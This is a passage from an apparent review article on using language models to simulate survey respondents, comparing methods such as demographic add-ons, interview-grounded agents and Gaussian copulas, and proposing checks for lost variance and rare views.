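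Training on one person's answer at a time can improve accuracy while reducing variety. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with written personas on an international survey. For one Llama model, training raised accuracy from 34.6 to 37.3 percent, but the divergence from the real distribution grew from 0.32 to 0.43.

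Predicting individual answers accurately can conflict with reproducing the group's variation. Suppose 60 percent of a group chooses A and 40 percent chooses B. A model that always answers A is right 60 percent of the time, while one that randomly answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent is right only 52 percent of the time. Researchers who judge models by accuracy alone therefore favor models that leave out the minority answer.

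Cao and colleagues instead train a small add-on for each demographic attribute, such as an age band or a country, and combine the ones that describe a person. This reduced the divergence to 0.24, with an accuracy of 38 percent. The method can simulate combinations of traits that were missing from the training data, but it assumes that the effects of traits roughly add up, so it might miss a need that arises only from a combination, like that of the deaf immigrant in the earlier example.

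### Giving the model more about each person

A model can also be given what a particular person has said about themselves, which none of these methods uses. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) gave a model about 175 of each person's answers from a European survey of people over 50, then asked it to predict an answer they had withheld. Across 15 questions, the average distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers was 0.28, compared with 0.42 when the model was given only seven demographic details.

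The extra survey answers helped less with the tails. The agents still gave too few extreme responses, and they never said "don't know" to a question about financial risk. On a compound interest calculation, agents with only demographic details were right almost every time. Those with survey answers made a few more mistakes, but far fewer than people did.

Links between answers only partly came back. In an earlier American study, saving for retirement depended on how financial knowledge, attention to the future and willingness to take risks combined. Only the agents with many survey answers showed statistically significant combined effects, but one of these ran in the opposite direction from the effect in the original study, and another had not appeared in that study.

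Interviews provide details that a questionnaire may not ask about. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and answered many of the same questions again two weeks later. In updated results, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 69.4 percent of answers to a large social survey from the interviews and 69.3 percent from people's other survey answers. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3 percent of the time.

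The table shows what changed when the model had both the interview and the survey answers.

| | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's own answer | 60% | 73% | 80% after two weeks |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

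This is the strongest evidence that a simulation can recover lasting differences between actual people. Simulated answers based only on a person's demographic details matched a generic simulation's answers more often than the person's own. Adding the interview and survey answers reversed this. But the simulated opinions were still almost twice as strongly correlated as those of real people, and their spread was too small. The extra information also did not improve predictions of how people played economic games for money.

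Park and colleagues paid participants $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A shorter interview may be enough, since removing 80 percent of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The interviews contained a direct answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the other half, the model had to rely on what is typical.

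### When simple statistics do as well

If other people have already answered the same questions, a researcher may not need a language model to simulate respondents. The researcher can instead use a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that records how common each answer is and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are related. To create a new respondent, a program draws correlated numbers from bell curves, one for each question, and converts each number into an answer so that every answer is as common as it was in the survey.

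*Plausible but Not Valid* compared this method with 37 language models on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The researchers simulated 100 of the employees and fitted the copula only to the other 163. The score combined the spread of answers, the correlations and several other features, with 1 as a perfect match. The copula scored 0.82 and the best language model 0.81, while those 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89.

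A model built from the simulated answers predicted real employees' answers worse, on average, than guessing the mean for everyone, while a model built from real answers explained 28 percent of the variance. Neither telling the language models to avoid bias nor showing them examples of real people's answers closed the gap between them and the employees.

Other studies found similar results. In Park and colleagues' data, a statistical model trained on other participants' answers reached 72.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.8 percent from interviews and surveys combined. A similar model in Garzón and colleagues' study predicted individuals better than the language model did on 11 of the 15 questions, although the language model came closer to the overall distribution on eight.

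These comparisons favour the statistical models, which used other people's answers to the exact question. The language models did not, so unlike a copula, they can be used on questions that nobody has answered yet. A copula also records only how pairs of questions are related, so it can miss a small group whose members are unusual only in how they combine three or more answers.

### Noise is not a missing person

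The table compares what the methods recover.

| Method | Human data it needs | Spread | Rare answers | Links between answers | Lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentages | None | Slightly too even | Often overstated | None | None |
| Weighted agents | Totals for other questions | Improved | Only if an agent gives them | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lasting predispositions | Totals for the same questions, by party | Matches the totals | Match the totals | Improved | Yes, but invented |
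| Training on percentages | Totals for many questions | Improved | Partly | Not tested | None |
| A person's other survey answers | About 175 answers each | Improved | Still too few extremes | Partly | Partly |
| Interview and survey answers | About two hours each, plus surveys | Improved | Not tested separately | Improved | Partly |

None of these methods can reliably recover a view that is absent from both the survey data and the model's training text. Adding variety does not solve this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 residents want the evening bus because the current last bus leaves before their shifts end. A modeller who doesn't know about them could give every resident a 2 percent chance of supporting the bus. The total would be right on average, but the supporters would be random residents, many of whom never work late. If the modeller asked everyone again, fewer than one resident on average would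 support the bus both times.

Matching the survey totals has the same weakness. It can produce the right number of supporters by changing the answers of the personas that were closest to support.

### What researchers check

Researchers often do not measure whether variation is missing. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* links the "average persona" to training that rewards a model for predicting common expressions over unusual ones. Its example is a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the popular human guesses of 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did. A researcher who looked only at the popular guesses would have missed the difference.

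The paper reviews 21 simulation studies published between 2023 and 2025. Fourteen compared their results with evidence about people, and all fourteen checked the average. Only nine of the 21 checked the variance, and seven of those found less variation in their simulations than among people. Of the 21 studies, nine asked questions that depend heavily on differences between individuals, such as when a population reaches a tipping point, but only four of these checked both the average and the variance.

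The paper proposes that researchers should limit their claims to the variation they have validated. If a simulation's average is right but its variance is too low, they should describe only broad patterns in the group, not exact shares or individual histories. If the average is wrong too, they may learn little about real people from it.

This rule is sensible, but it isn't strict enough near a tipping point, where a variance that is even slightly too low can produce the wrong broad pattern, as in Granovetter's crowds. Matching the variance also doesn't guarantee that a small group at one end of the distribution is still represented.

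*PLURAL* confirmed that its training data kept most of the variety among people within each country, but it scored the trained models on each country's average values. The results support the claim that the models moved closer to national averages, but do not show whether the models preserved disagreement within a country.

### Checks for a simulated population

Anyone with survey answers from real people can run most of these checks without special software:

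1. Compare the simulation with an equal split across all answers, the survey's overall result, and a demographic lookup table like the one Chen and colleagues used. If other people have answered the same questions, add a copula.
2. Report the error separately for the rarest answers. If the real shares are 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 percent and the simulated ones are 52, 31, 17, 0 and 0, only 5 percent of answers would have to change, but two views have disappeared.
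3. Measure the variation within groups and between groups separately.
4. Compare the correlations between questions with those among real people, especially for unrelated topics.
5. Ask the same simulated people again in different words, and compare how many change sides with the number in a human survey that was repeated.
6. Leave one topic or group out when building the simulation, then see how well it predicts that topic or group.

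Two samples of real people differ, so a perfect score is the wrong target. Researchers can set a realistic limit by splitting the human answers in half and comparing the halves.

Rare views require the largest human samples to check. If 1 percent of a population holds a view, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten of them, but by chance the number could plausibly range from four to 16. Researchers would usually need a much larger survey, or extra participants from the groups most likely to hold the view.
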